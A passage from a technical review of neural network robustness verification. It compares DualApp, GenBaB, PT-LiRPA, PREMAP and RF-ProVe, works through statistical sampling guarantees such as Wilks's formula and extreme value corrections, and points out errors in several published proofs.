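| MNIST, fully connected | 3.8 s | 2.3 s | 14.4 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 1.1 s | 2.3 s | 3.3 s |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 34.2 s |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 1.8 s | 0.9 s | 6.5 s |

α,β-CROWN's times suggest that it did little or no branching, since that can take minutes per image. The comparison therefore says more about the tools' initial bounds than about what α,β-CROWN can prove with a longer time limit. It also predates the version of α,β-CROWN that can branch on general activation functions.

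### Why a narrower inner range gave better results

When DualApp finds its inner ranges with a single gradient step, the certified radius depends on the step's length. Xue and colleagues tried lengths from 0.05ε to ε in increments of 0.05ε. On a network with one hidden layer of 150 neurons, the radius was largest at a length of about 0.45ε. Three other networks in the appendix gave the same result.

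Surprisingly, a less accurate inner range led to a better certificate. With one hidden layer, a full step finds every neuron's actual range exactly, while a step of 0.45ε finds only 45% of it.

The outer range already guarantees soundness, so the inner range only determines where the line touches the curve. The best point of contact is usually not at an end of the neuron's range, because the line needs to be tight at the input where the network's bound reaches its worst value, and most neurons are inside their ranges at that input.

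A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons shows the effect. Let both inputs vary over [−1, 1], and let

y = σ(z₁) + σ(z₂), z₁ = 2 + x₁ + x₂, z₂ = 2 + x₁ − x₂.

Both pre-activations have the actual range [0, 4]. The sigmoid is concave there, so every tangent is a valid upper line. They cannot both reach 4 at the same input, because one needs x₂ = 1 and the other x₂ = −1. The maximum of y is 2σ(3) = 1.905, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, where both pre-activations are 3.

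If both upper lines touch at t, the terms in x₂ cancel and the upper bound on y is

2(σ(t) + σ′(t)(3 − t)).

A gradient step of length aε puts the inner upper end at t = 2 + 2a:

| Step length | Upper end of the inner range | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25ε | 2.5 | 1.918 |
| 0.5ε | 3 | 1.905 |
| 0.75ε | 3.5 | 1.913 |
| ε | 4 | 1.929 |

Half a step gives the exact maximum. The full step finds the actual range but gives the loosest bound in the table. If z₂ were also 2 + x₁ + x₂, both neurons would reach 4 at the same input, and the full step would be best.

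This is also why NeWise does well on some networks. *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced NeWise, found that existing rules for choosing the tightest line at each neuron were superior only on specific networks. It instead defines tightness for the network as a whole, and shows that finding the tightest such lines is a complex non-convex optimization problem. In a monotonic network, such as one with no negative weights, the neurons reach their upper ends together, and tangents at the ends are provably the tightest. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is why NeWise did best on the network that the published version omits. That network could still have negative weights, since a network with weights of both signs can also be monotonic.

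When many neurons respond to different patterns, each is likely to be closer to the centre of its range at the worst input. If 150 neurons had independent, normally distributed weights and equal influence on the output, each would on average be about 8% (1/√150) of the way from the centre to the end of its range. Trained neurons respond to some of the same patterns and differ in influence, which may explain why the best step was much longer than 0.08ε. Very short steps also produce points of contact that often fail the validity check, and DualApp replaces those that fail with d.

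The best length therefore depends on the network, and 0.45ε is not a general rule. Choosing a separate point for each neuron would also be better.

In a network with one hidden layer, interval propagation can produce the same lines without a gradient, because it gives each neuron's exact range. A gradient step of 0.45ε reaches the point 45% of the way from the centre of that range to its upper end. In deeper networks the two methods differ, because a gradient step gives information about the actual range that the outer range does not. An experiment that placed tangents at a fixed fraction of the outer range would show how much this information helps. NeWise and VeriNet come close to testing the end and the middle of the range, but neither paper tests the points in between.

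A verifier could also adjust the points of contact directly to improve the final bound, as α,β-CROWN adjusts the slopes of the lower lines for ReLUs. The lines would remain sound as long as every point passes the validity check. An inner range could still provide a good starting point.

### Splitting curved activation functions

Even the best pair of lines leaves a gap around a curved function. Current verifiers reduce this gap by branch and bound, which splits the range and bounds each part separately. The lines fit better over these shorter ranges, although a sigmoid is still curved on both sides of any split, whereas a ReLU split at zero is linear on each side.

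*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces a general version of this called GenBaB. It chooses a neuron with outer range [l, u] and a point p between l and u. It then creates two subproblems, one where the neuron's range is [l, p] and one where it is [p, u]. It draws new lines in each and bounds the output as it would for a ReLU network.

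Shi and colleagues choose p to minimize the total area between the upper and lower lines on the two sides. The best p depends only on the function and on l and u, not on the image being verified, so GenBaB computes it in advance for a grid of ranges and stores the results in a table. It looks up the closest range during verification.

The choice of p makes a large difference. For a sigmoid with outer range [−2, 3], the smallest possible area between two valid lines is about 0.53. Splitting at zero, as for a ReLU, reduces the total area to 0.36, and splitting at the midpoint, 0.5, reduces it to 0.29. The best split, at about 1.5, separates the flat right-hand part of the curve from the steeper part and reduces the total area to 0.19.

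GenBaB also has to choose which neuron to split. Computing the new output bound for every candidate would take too long, so it uses linear bounds it has already computed to estimate how much each split would improve the output bound. This leaves time for more splits.

Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on networks with sigmoid, tanh and sine activations, and with GeLU, a smooth function similar to ReLU. The method also handles the multiplications and divisions in vision transformers and in LSTMs, which process sequences. Branching helped especially with strongly curved functions. On a sine network with four layers of 100 neurons, it increased the share of verified instances from 4% to 60%.

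α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the annual competition in 2023 and 2024, now uses Shi and colleagues' GenBaB to handle S-shaped functions by splitting outer ranges. GenBaB chooses its split points from l and u alone, without using inner ranges. Inner ranges could still help to choose the lines within each subproblem, because DualApp's validity check works on any outer range, including one shortened by a split. Marzari and colleagues' PT-LiRPA does combine sampled ranges with branch and bound, but it replaces the outer ranges with the sampled ones and so gives up the certainty that DualApp's check preserves.

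## Guarantees that hold for most of the input region

Marzari and colleagues offer a statistical guarantee for PT-LiRPA instead of certainty. The bounds hold on at least a chosen share of the input region, with a confidence that the user chooses. However, the inputs that the guarantee leaves out tend to be the ones an attacker would pick.

### Wilks's formula

The guarantee goes back to Samuel Wilks's *Statistical Prediction with Special Reference to the Problem of Tolerance Limits* (1942), which studies how much of a population lies between the smallest and largest values in a random sample. Here the population is the input region. The *coverage* of a neuron's estimated range is the share of the region, by volume, on which the neuron's value falls inside that range.

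Take the upper end alone. The largest of n sampled values leaves more than a share 1 − R uncovered only if every sample misses the part of the region, of size 1 − R, where the neuron's values are highest. Each sample misses it with probability R, so the upper end covers at least a share R with confidence

1 − Rⁿ.

For both ends together, imagine lining up the whole region in order of the neuron's value. The n samples cut this line into n + 1 slices of random size, and the range misses the first and the last. By symmetry, the total size of these two slices has the same distribution as the total size of the last two. That total is at most 1 − R exactly when at least two samples fall in the top 1 − R. The confidence is therefore

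1 − Rⁿ − n(1 − R)Rⁿ⁻¹ = 1 − nRⁿ⁻¹ + (n − 1)Rⁿ.

NCSS's *Tolerance Intervals for Any Data (Nonparametric)*, a statistical software manual, gives an equivalent condition. With R = 0.99, 459 samples give 99% confidence for one end of the range but only 94.4% for both.

| Coverage | Confidence | Samples for one end | Samples for both ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 99% | 459 | 662 |
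| 99.9% | 99% | 4,603 | 6,636 |

Neither formula depends on the number of inputs or any other property of the network. With 784 inputs, the range observed in 1,000 samples is typically less than a tenth as wide as a first-layer neuron's full range. Yet with 99.95% confidence, the neuron's activation stays within that observed range on at least 99% of the input region, because the inputs' effects mostly cancel on almost all of the region.

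### A one-sided formula for a two-sided range

Lemma 3.1 in the journal version of PT-LiRPA gives the confidence 1 − Rⁿ for the whole range, from the smallest sampled value to the largest. That formula applies to one end of the range, so the lemma is false as stated. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025), a related paper by the same three authors and a fourth, correctly states the result for one end at a time.

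PT-LiRPA needs both ends, because a value beyond either end of the estimated range can make the bound false.

The error is easy to fix, because the two-sided formula needs only 44% more samples at 99% coverage and 99% confidence. An uncorrected error grows with the size of the network.

### From one neuron to the output

A verifier needs ranges for all m neurons at once. Marzari and colleagues divide the permitted failures among them. Each neuron's range may miss a share (1 − R)/m of the region, and must achieve this with confidence ψ^(1/m), where ψ is the confidence wanted for the whole network. With the one-sided formula, each neuron then needs

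n ≥ ln(1 − ψ^(1/m)) / ln(1 − (1 − R)/m)

samples. The missed shares add up to at most 1 − R. On the rest of the region every neuron stays inside its estimated range, so every line lies on the correct side of its ReLU and the backward pass gives a correct bound on the output. Theorem 3.4 concludes that, with confidence ψ, the linear lower bound on f holds for at least a share R of the inputs.

For 2,000 neurons, with R and ψ both 99%, the formula requires 2.4 million samples per neuron, or 4.9 billion runs of the network if each neuron is sampled separately. Using the one-sided formula instead of the two-sided one also makes a larger difference here than for a single neuron. With this many samples, the two-sided formula gives a confidence of only about 88%, and reaching 99% takes 23% more samples.

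The proof assumes a separate sample for each neuron because it multiplies the neurons' confidences together. Separate samples are unnecessary, because the probability that at least one range fails is at most the sum of the individual failure probabilities, whether or not the failures are independent. Using one batch for all 2,000 neurons therefore lowers the guaranteed confidence only from 99% to 98.995% and cuts the number of runs by a factor of 2,000.

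Sharing a batch also allows a much better estimate of the coverage. Suppose we draw one more input after the first n. It falls outside some neuron's range only if it gives that neuron its smallest or largest value among all n + 1 inputs. At most 2m of the inputs can hold such a record, and each input is equally likely to be the last one drawn. The probability is therefore at most

2m/(n + 1).

This is also an upper bound on the average share of the region where at least one neuron's activation falls outside its estimated range. For 2,000 neurons and the 350,000 samples that Marzari and colleagues use in their experiments, the bound is 1.1%.

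A theorem from scenario optimization, which studies decisions based on randomly drawn constraints, turns this average into a guarantee. The confidence is at least the probability that 2m or more of the n samples fall in a part of the region that has size 1 − R. With m = 1, this bound is the two-sided formula above.

| Method for 2,000 neurons, R = ψ = 99% | Samples per batch | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
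| One-sided formula, separate batches (not valid for both ends) | 2.4 million | 4.9 billion |
| Two-sided formula, separate batches | 3.0 million | 6.0 billion |
| Two-sided formula, one shared batch | 3.0 million | 3.0 million |
| Scenario theorem, one shared batch | 415,000 | 415,000 |

The single batch in PT-LiRPA's algorithm is a good choice, even though the proof does not cover it. By the scenario theorem, 350,000 samples are enough to conclude with 99% confidence that 2,000 neurons all stay within their estimated ranges on about 98.8% of the input region.

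### The toy network with sampled ranges

In the toy network, 10,000 samples gave the range [−4.96, 6.97] for z₁ and [−35.96, 21.9] for z₃. The upper line for z₃ then has slope 0.378 and intercept 13.61, so

f ≥ −2(0.378z₃ + 13.61) + z₄ = −1.03a₁ + 2.51a₂ − 27.2.

Replacing a₁ with its upper line, 0.584z₁ + 2.90, and a₂ with 0 gives

f ≥ −1.2x₁ − 0.6x₂ − 30.2.

The minimum over the box is −34.4. The same procedure for the upper bound gives 24.2. CROWN with interval ranges gave [−42, 24.3], and the actual range is [−33, 18.9].

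Nearly all of the improvement at the lower end is legitimate, since the actual range of z₃ would give −34.6. The upper bound falls from 24.3 to 24.2 only because the sampled ranges of z₁ and z₂ are too narrow. This drop is an error, since the upper bound depends only on those two ranges and interval propagation already gives them exactly. Taking the first layer's ranges from interval propagation would avoid the error with almost no extra computation.

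Marzari and colleagues write that 10,000 samples suffice here for 99.9% coverage with 99% confidence. But their own formula requires about 24,000 samples per neuron, counting only the four hidden neurons. With 10,000 samples, the formula gives a confidence of 71%, and its two-sided version gives 26%. The scenario theorem gives 78% with 10,000 samples and would require about 16,000 for 99%.

The estimated ranges hold on a larger share of the box than any of these figures. They fail only in small triangles next to the extreme points, which together make up about 0.01% of the box's area. The linear lower bound holds on the whole box, although the theorem guarantees it on only 99.9%.

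Sampling the output directly gives a guarantee of this form without ranges for hidden neurons or a linear relaxation. Wilks's formula applies to the output as well as to hidden neurons, so the smallest of 4,603 sampled outputs is, with 99% confidence, a lower bound on f for 99.9% of the region. In the toy network, the smallest of the 10,000 sampled outputs was −32.82, which is higher than −34.4, and f falls below −32.82 on only about 0.0015% of the box.

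PT-LiRPA's relaxation is therefore hard to justify by the coverage guarantee alone. It makes more sense under the paper's second guarantee, which widens the ranges using the gaps between extreme samples and is meant to cover the whole region.

### Attackers choose their inputs

A network can satisfy a guarantee for 99.9% of the region and still be easy to attack, as the ten-input example shows. This can also happen with less unusual networks. If random perturbations of size ε change the label of a linear classifier with 784 equally weighted inputs once in 1,000 tries, an attacker can change it with perturbations of about 6% of ε. A sampled range leaves out the inputs that push a neuron to an extreme, which are the kind of inputs that gradient attacks search for.

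Marzari and colleagues criticize worst-case verification because formal solvers "treat all violations equally", so one isolated bad input invalidates a region just as a large unsafe area does. That result is of little use for judging how a network behaves under ordinary disturbances. Formal methods also give no useful information about perturbations larger than the certified radius. Marzari and colleagues therefore present their method as a complement to formal verification, and concede that its coverage guarantee is "weaker" than those of some other probabilistic methods.

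A guarantee that holds for most of the input region is reasonable when chance determines the input. Nuclear engineers, for example, use Wilks's formula with accident simulations run under randomly drawn conditions. *Wilks' formula applied to computational tools* attributes the formula's popularity in the industry to its simplicity and its fit with established regulatory frameworks. A developer deciding what to fix would also want to distinguish a network that fails on a thousandth of the region from one that fails on half of it.

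Even without an attacker, the share of the box where a bound fails can differ from the probability of a failure in use, because uniform sampling changes each pixel independently, while real disturbances often change many pixels together. If a passing cloud darkens every pixel by almost ε, the image moves close to a corner of the box, where uniform samples almost never fall. The coverage guarantee gives such images almost no weight, however common they are.

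The permitted failure rate also has to suit the application. A controller that makes ten decisions a second, each with an independent 0.1% chance of failure, fails every 100 seconds on average. Showing with 99% confidence that the failure rate is at most one in a billion requires 4.6 billion samples without a failure. If a system has to withstand deliberate attacks, the guarantee must cover every input, because an attacker needs only one that fails.

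### Guaranteed pieces of the safe region

Some methods describe where the safe part of a region is, rather than bounding its size. The *preimage* of an output property is the set of inputs in the region whose outputs satisfy it, such as all states in which a controller steers left. Knowing where a network fails can help developers debug it, collect more training data or switch to a backup system. Computing the preimage exactly is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula.

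*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds part of the preimage from pieces on which the property certainly holds. It first computes a linear lower bound on the network's output, as CROWN does. Wherever this bound satisfies the property, the network must too.

In the toy network, for example, CROWN with interval ranges cannot prove that f ≥ −40 on the whole box, because its bound falls to −42. But the bound itself is a function of the input:

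f ≥ −1.75x₁ − 0.875x₂ − 35.875.

The right-hand side is at least −40 wherever x₁ + 0.5x₂ ≤ 2.357. This excludes only a triangle at the corner (2, 3) with 8.2% of the box's area, so one backward pass proves the property for the other 91.8%. PREMAP then splits the region and computes new bounds for each part, which increases the proven share.

Zhang and colleagues describe statistical robustness as a weaker notion of robustness, since it requires only that a certain proportion of nearby inputs get the same label. Their own quantitative properties also concern a proportion of the inputs, but they aim to prove that proportion exactly and use sampling only to guide the splitting.

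Björklund, Zaitsev and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, adapt PREMAP to larger networks. One of their improvements addresses the shortage of samples after repeated splits. When too few samples remain in a part of the region, the algorithm draws new ones from the whole box and keeps those that fall in that part. Once this becomes too wasteful, it switches to *hit-and-run* sampling:

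1. Start at a point inside a polytope that contains the part.
2. Choose a random direction and find where the line in that direction leaves the polytope.
3. Move to a random point on the line between those limits.
4. Repeat several times before recording a sample, so that successive samples are less alike.

The polytope can be larger than the part itself, so the algorithm still checks each sample. If all samples fall on one side of a split, the algorithm can ignore the other side. This is safe because the result includes only the pieces the algorithm has proved, so ignoring a piece only makes the result smaller.

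In the algorithm Björklund and colleagues print, every input in the returned pieces certainly satisfies the property. The algorithm stops when these pieces make up a chosen share of the preimage, usually 90%, but it estimates both volumes by sampling, so the 90% is a statistical estimate. They describe their quantitative guarantees as exact, which is therefore only partly true of this algorithm. Knowing for certain what share of the region is proven would require the exact volumes of the pieces, which take a lot of computation when the input has many dimensions.

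The experiments use images in which an attacker controls a small patch, between 3 × 3 and 6 × 6 pixels, and can give it any colours. For a convolutional network that classifies traffic signs, the new version of the method reached the 90% target within ten minutes in 185 of 342 harder cases, up from 54. This does not make the network safe from patch attacks, because an attacker can choose colours outside the proven pieces, and some of those colours may change the label.

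### RF-ProVe

RF-ProVe, the method of Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, allows a small error within the pieces in exchange for speed. It runs the network on 20,000 random inputs and trains a collection of decision trees to predict which inputs satisfy the property. Each tree divides the region into boxes. RF-ProVe takes the boxes that contain only satisfying inputs and tests them with new samples. A box passes if all

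n = ln δ / ln R

new samples satisfy the property. By the one-sided formula, an impure box, one in which less than a share R satisfies the property, passes with probability below δ. The experiments use R = 0.995 and δ = 0.001, so each test takes 1,379 samples.

The new samples are important because the trees choose boxes that look pure on the training inputs. Testing the boxes on new samples reduced the measured error from over 3% to 0.3% on two of the three control tasks. The algorithm skips this test for boxes that already contain n satisfying training inputs, even though the formula does not apply to inputs that the trees used to choose the box.

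Two further steps in the proof do not hold up:

- **Many tests.** The confidence of 99.9% applies to one box. A forest of 2,000 trees of depth five can propose up to 32,000 boxes, so several impure ones could pass. Achieving 99.9% for all of them together would take about 3,450 samples per box.
- **Overlaps.** The proof adds up the boxes' volumes as if they were disjoint, but they can overlap. With four inputs, eight boxes could share a pure core and each extend beyond it in a different direction. If each extension is entirely impure and makes up 0.5% of its box, the error in the combined region is 3.9%.

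The theorem about how much of the preimage RF-ProVe finds is also far from the experiments. For four inputs and trees of depth five, it needs more than a billion training inputs. In practice the reported share comes from 10,000 test samples, as it does for PREMAP in the same comparison:

| Control task | PREMAP: share found, pieces, time | RF-ProVe: share found, pieces, time |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding aircraft collisions | 90.8%, 15, 12.8 s | 90.5%, 15, 0.3 s |
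| Balancing a pole on a cart | 75.5%, 66, 32 s | 76.8%, 22, 4.5 s |
| Landing a spacecraft | 75.1%, 97, 85 s | 75.6%, 42, 59 s |
| Rejoining an aircraft formation | 78.7%, 1,002, 656 s | 90.1%, 136, 66 s |

RF-ProVe's measured errors were between 0.06% and 0.3%, within the permitted 0.5%, so the gaps in the proof had little effect here. Its speed advantage depends on which version of PREMAP it is compared with. Björklund and colleagues' version took 0.16 seconds on the collision task and 37 seconds on the landing task, though on a different computer. It was slower than RF-ProVe on the pole task, and on the formation task it found only 21% of the preimage in ten minutes. That version split neurons, which suits large networks but works less well than splitting inputs on the pole and formation tasks.

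### Certain bounds on a probability

A statement about most inputs can also be proved with certainty, rather than at a statistical confidence level. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) starts from a known probability distribution over the inputs. Its algorithm computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the probability that the output satisfies a property, then narrows them by branch and bound. This reduced solving times on various benchmarks from tens of minutes to tens of seconds.

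*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses samples to locate the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, and regression trees to divide the region along it. The samples only guide the search, as in DualApp, and the resulting range for the probability of a safe output is guaranteed.

Both methods require a known input distribution, but in practice the distribution is often uncertain. A *probability box*, or p-box, expresses this uncertainty as lower and upper limits on the cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability that a quantity is at most a given value. An earlier method propagates p-boxes through ReLU networks as sets and gives guaranteed bounds on the probability that a property holds. These bounds can be loose for the same reason as other outer bounds.

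Chwiałkowski, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks with Sampling-Based Probability Box Propagation*, propagate samples instead. They choose samples that densely cover the input p-boxes, and prove error bounds that depend on how dense the covering is. These error bounds are certain, whereas Wilks's guarantee holds only with a given confidence because it relies on random sampling. They tested the method on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, both as a verifier and to measure how loose the set-based bounds are.

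These networks have only five inputs, so a grid with ten values per input would have 100,000 points. With 784 inputs, it would have 10⁷⁸⁴. The number of samples required by Wilks's formula doesn't grow with the number of inputs, but only because the formula allows the samples to miss part of the region.

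## Estimating the missed part of a range from extreme samples

Wilks's formula bounds the fraction of the input region where a neuron's value falls outside its sampled range, but not how far outside the value can fall. PT-LiRPA's second guarantee is meant to cover the whole region, so Marzari and colleagues widen each sampled range by an amount that depends on the gaps between its most extreme samples.

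The method comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest and smallest values in a sample. Laurens de Haan applied it to this problem in *Estimation of the Minimum of a Function Using Order Statistics* (1981). The true minimum is probably not far below the smallest sampled values if those values lie close together, but it may be much lower if they are far apart.

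### From a gap to a confidence interval

Let l be the neuron's actual minimum over the region, and let Y₁ ≤ Y₂ ≤ … be the sampled values in increasing order. The method assumes that, for small t, the neuron's value is below l + t on a share of the region proportional to

tᵃ.

The number a, called the *tail index*, depends on the shape of the function around its minimum. If the function has d inputs and a smooth minimum inside the region, the points where its value is within t of the minimum form an ellipsoid whose radii grow as √t. The ellipsoid's volume grows as t^(d/2), so a = d/2. If the minimum is at a corner where the function is linear, those points form a corner piece with sides proportional to t. Its volume grows as t^d, so a = d.

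The derivation takes three steps:

1. For each sampled value, consider the share of the region where the neuron's value is lower still. For random samples these shares are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Given the second smallest share, the smallest is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and it, so their ratio is also uniform.
2. By the assumption, that ratio equals ((Y₁ − l)/(Y₂ − l))ᵃ. The probability that (Y₁ − l)/(Y₂ − l) is at most r is therefore rᵃ.
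3. Setting r = (1 − p)^(1/a) makes this probability 1 − p. Solving for the unknown distance Y₁ − l gives, with confidence 1 − p,

Y₁ − l ≤ (Y₂ − Y₁) / ((1 − p)^(−1/a) − 1).

For small p, the right-hand side is about a/p times the gap Y₂ − Y₁. The same formula applies to the maximum, using the two largest samples.

*Confidence intervals for the minimum of a function using extreme value statistics* (de Carvalho, 2011) proves this result and repeats de Haan's advice to set a = d/2. At a corner the correct value is d, but using d/2 there lowers the confidence only from 99% to 98%. De Haan considered uniform sampling of a function with a single minimum point. *Estimation of the extreme value and the extreme points* gives conditions under which a limit law of this kind also holds for other sampling distributions.

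The intervals are wide even in easy cases. De Carvalho tested the method on standard functions of two inputs, with 1,000 trials of 10,000 samples each. For the Beale function, whose minimum is 0, the smallest sample averaged 0.0048. The lower end of the interval averaged −0.04 at 90% confidence and −0.50 at 99%, so the 99% interval extended about 100 times as far below the true minimum as the smallest sample was above it.

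In 1980, Boender, Rinnooy Kan and colleagues had already combined this interval with local search in *A Stochastic Method for Global Optimization*. Their algorithm takes the lower end of the interval from the random samples and the upper end from the best point the search found. Finding a value below the lower end shows that the interval at that confidence level is wrong. Gradient search could check PT-LiRPA's widened ranges in the same way.

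### The exponent in PT-LiRPA

The journal version of PT-LiRPA prints the correction as

(Y₂ − Y₁) / ((1 − p)^(−a) − 1),

with −a in place of −1/a. The same exponent appears in Lemma 3.6, in Theorem 3.7 and in the algorithm.

It would be correct if a stood for the reciprocal of the tail index, but it doesn't. Marzari and colleagues estimate a from the samples as

a ≈ ln ν / ln((Y_ν − Y₃)/(Y₃ − Y₂)),

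where ν is a larger rank, in their experiments n^0.85 for n samples. Near the minimum, the distance of the k-th smallest sample from l grows as k^(1/a). The ratio inside the logarithm therefore grows as ν^(1/a), and the formula returns a itself. Boender and colleagues do define their index as the reciprocal, and their exponent is the negative of that index. Anyone who combined their version of the interval with an estimate of a would make exactly this mistake.

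For small p, the printed correction is too small by a factor of about a². Its actual confidence is (1 − p)^(a²). With a = 5 and p = 0.01:

| Exponent | Correction | Actual confidence |
|---|---|---|
| −1/a | 497 gaps | 99% |
| −a | 19.4 gaps | 78% |

The two exponents agree when a = 1, which is the tail index of a smooth function of two inputs with its minimum inside the region. Many standard test problems have this form, so a trial run on one of them would not reveal the error. Only the released code can show which exponent the experiments used.

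### The theorem and the algorithm

Theorem 3.7 applies the correction to both ends of a neuron's sampled range. Each end fails with probability at most p, so the widened range contains the neuron's value on the whole region with confidence at least 1 − 2p. For a network with m neurons, the union bound adds up the failure probabilities of all 2m ends, so all the ranges are correct with confidence at least

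1 − 2mp.

As with the coverage guarantee, one batch of samples can serve every neuron, and correct ranges lead to a correct final bound.

The theorem states its guarantee for any number of samples, but the limit law holds only as that number grows to infinity. The theorem also uses the estimated a in place of the true value.

The full verifier combines the widened ranges with branch and bound:

1. Run a gradient attack (PGD) on the whole region, and stop if it finds a counterexample.
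2. Draw n random inputs, sort each neuron's values, estimate a at both ends and widen the range.
3. Compute linear bounds on the output with CROWN or one of its successors, using the widened ranges.
4. If the bounds don't settle the question, split the region or an unstable neuron. Then sample again and compute new ranges and bounds for each part.
5. Stop when an attack succeeds on some part, when the upper bound on some part is negative, or when every part has a positive lower bound.

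Marzari and colleagues conclude that the network is robust with confidence 1 − 2mp if every part passes. But that figure applies to one set of ranges, and the algorithm estimates a new set for every part. With k parts, the union bound gives only 1 − 2mpk, so keeping the same confidence across 1,000 parts requires a p 1,000 times smaller.

Even without branching, p must be 0.0000025 for 2,000 neurons and 99% confidence. With a = 5, the correct formula then adds two million gaps to each end of every range, and the printed formula adds 80,000. Ranges this wide are useless. The algorithm doesn't cap them, but a verifier could cap them at the outer range from interval propagation, since the true range lies inside both. The widened ranges would then never make the bound looser than the original method's.

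### Samples that are nowhere near the extreme

De Haan's interval uses the two smallest samples to predict how the function behaves between them and the minimum. This works only if the samples are close enough to the minimum for the power law tᵃ to hold there.

With hundreds of inputs, the largest samples are not close enough to the maximum for the power law to hold. For the sum of 784 inputs, the maximum of 784ε is at a corner, so a = 784. The power law starts to hold only within roughly 200ε of the maximum, and points that close make up less than one part in 10³⁶² of the box. The largest of 350,000 samples is about 75ε.

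Out where the samples are, the sum looks like a normal distribution, and the estimator typically returns an a of about 3 instead of 784. The gap between the two largest samples averages about 3.4ε. With p = 0.01, this leads to the following estimates of the upper end:

| Method | Typical upper end |
|---|---|
| Largest of 350,000 samples | 75ε |
| Printed correction, estimated a | 190ε |
| Correction with −1/a, estimated a | 1,150ε |
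| Correction with −1/a, true a | 265,000ε |
| Actual maximum | 784ε |

The correction as printed reaches the actual maximum less than 1% of the time, although its nominal confidence is 99%. With the correct exponent and the estimated *a*, it reaches the maximum about half the time, and the estimate is on average far above the maximum.

In a 2018 article in the *Journal of Global Optimization*, Pepelyshev, Zhigljavsky and Žilinskas show that statistical estimates of a global minimum suffer from the curse of dimensionality. They also show that replacing random points with more evenly spread ones gives no visible advantage in high dimensions.

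The correction is more useful with fewer inputs. In the ten-input example, the neuron's maximum is 1, while the largest of 350,000 samples is about −1.4. The gap between the two largest samples averages 0.24, and the printed correction adds about 8 on average. The corrected estimate reaches the true maximum about three times in four, which is short of 99% but better than the uncorrected estimate, which never reaches it.

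Marzari and colleagues discuss a different difficulty. The theory they cite assumes a differentiable function, but ReLU networks have kinks. They propose splitting every unstable ReLU so that the network is linear on each part. The limit law doesn't require this, because a piecewise linear function also follows a power law around a single minimum point, with a = d. Splitting also doesn't bring the samples closer to the minimum.

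### The toy network again

In the toy network, 10,000 samples from two inputs come close to every extreme, so the power law should hold. All the relevant extremes have a = 2. Marzari and colleagues report these corrected ranges:

| Neuron | Actual range | Sampled | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | [−5, 7] | [−4.96, 6.97] | [−5.02, 6.99] |
| z₂ | [−10, 18] | [−9.91, 17.98] | [−10.00, 18.10] |
| z₃ | [−36, 22] | [−35.96, 21.9] | [−36.21, 22.28] |
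| z₄ | [0, 20] | [0, 19.91] | [0, 19.92] |
| f | [−33, 18.86] | [−32.82, 18.8] | [−34.02, 18.83] |

Three of the nine corrected ends, the upper ends for z₁, z₄ and f, are still too low. The count of nine excludes the lower end of z₄, where sampling finds the exact value. With 99% confidence at each end, the expected number of misses would be 0.09.

The reported corrections, 0.06 and 0.02, are much smaller than the formula gives at 99% confidence. For z₁, the two most extreme samples are 0.035 apart on average. At 99% confidence, the correct formula adds about 200 times this gap, or 7, and the printed one adds about 50 times the gap, or 1.7. The example does not give its value of p, but corrections about the size of a single gap correspond to a confidence far below 99%.

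For z₃, a true 99% correction would put the upper end at about 45 on average. Interval propagation gives 28 for certain.

Even so, the corrected ranges in the example give a correct lower bound on the output, −34.9. The uncorrected ranges give −34.4, and CROWN with interval ranges gives −42.

### What the experiments measured

The estimated errors of 8% to 10% on six MNIST networks, reported in the section on random sampling, are the size of this correction for p = 0.01. They measure how much the method adds, not how far the samples are from the true minimum, so if the correction is too small, the reported error is too small as well.

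The choice of ν has the same problem. Marzari and colleagues tried exponents between 0 and 1 for ν = n^ξ and chose ξ = 0.85 because the estimated error was low and stable there. They add that one can tune ξ to minimize the error without knowing the true bound. But this tuning minimizes the correction, and a smaller correction is better only if the corrected estimate still reaches the true minimum. With 350,000 samples, ξ = 0.85 gives ν ≈ 52,000, so the estimate of a depends on the lowest 15% of the samples, most of which are far from extreme.

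Another test, on a network with 45,000 neurons, compared ranges from smaller samples with those from 350,000. The average difference fell below 0.001 somewhere between 300,000 and 350,000 samples. Neither this result nor DualApp's plateau at 1,000 samples shows how much of the range the samples missed.

In one experiment, Marzari and colleagues compared the method's bounds with exact ranges. They used a single image and an MNIST network small enough for an exact solver to compute the range of each of the ten outputs. The bounds from α-CROWN, a version of CROWN that optimizes its lower lines, enclosed the exact ranges. When α-CROWN used PT-LiRPA's ranges for the hidden neurons, its bounds were tighter and still enclosed the exact ranges.

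They then repeated the test with different values of p. PT-LiRPA's bounds were correct and tighter than α-CROWN's for every 1 − p from 0.8 up to 0.995. Above 0.995, the bounds were looser. They found the same loss of tightness on a tanh network and a sigmoid network, for which they had no exact ranges.

This result undermines the confidence levels in the other experiments. The network has at least 1,024 neurons, so 99% confidence in all its ranges together requires 1 − p to be above 0.999995, far above the value at which PT-LiRPA loses its advantage. At p = 0.005, the union bound is 1 − 2 · 1,024 · 0.005, or about −9, so it gives no guarantee.

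### Certified radii

The main experiment compares certified radii on seven networks, with ten random test images for each. Marzari and colleagues state that they chose p so that 1 − 2mp was at least 99%. It is hard to see how the method could beat CROWN by the reported margins with that choice. They may have used p = 0.01 for each end, as in the error estimates.

The comparison includes two other probabilistic methods. PROVEN (2019) combines linear bounds with concentration inequalities, which limit how far a sum of random quantities is likely to stray from its mean. It bounds the probability of a wrong answer when the perturbation is random. Randomized smoothing (2019) builds a new classifier, which answers with the label the original network gives most often when random noise is added to the input. These are the average radii:

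| Network | CROWN | PROVEN | Smoothing | PT-LiRPA |
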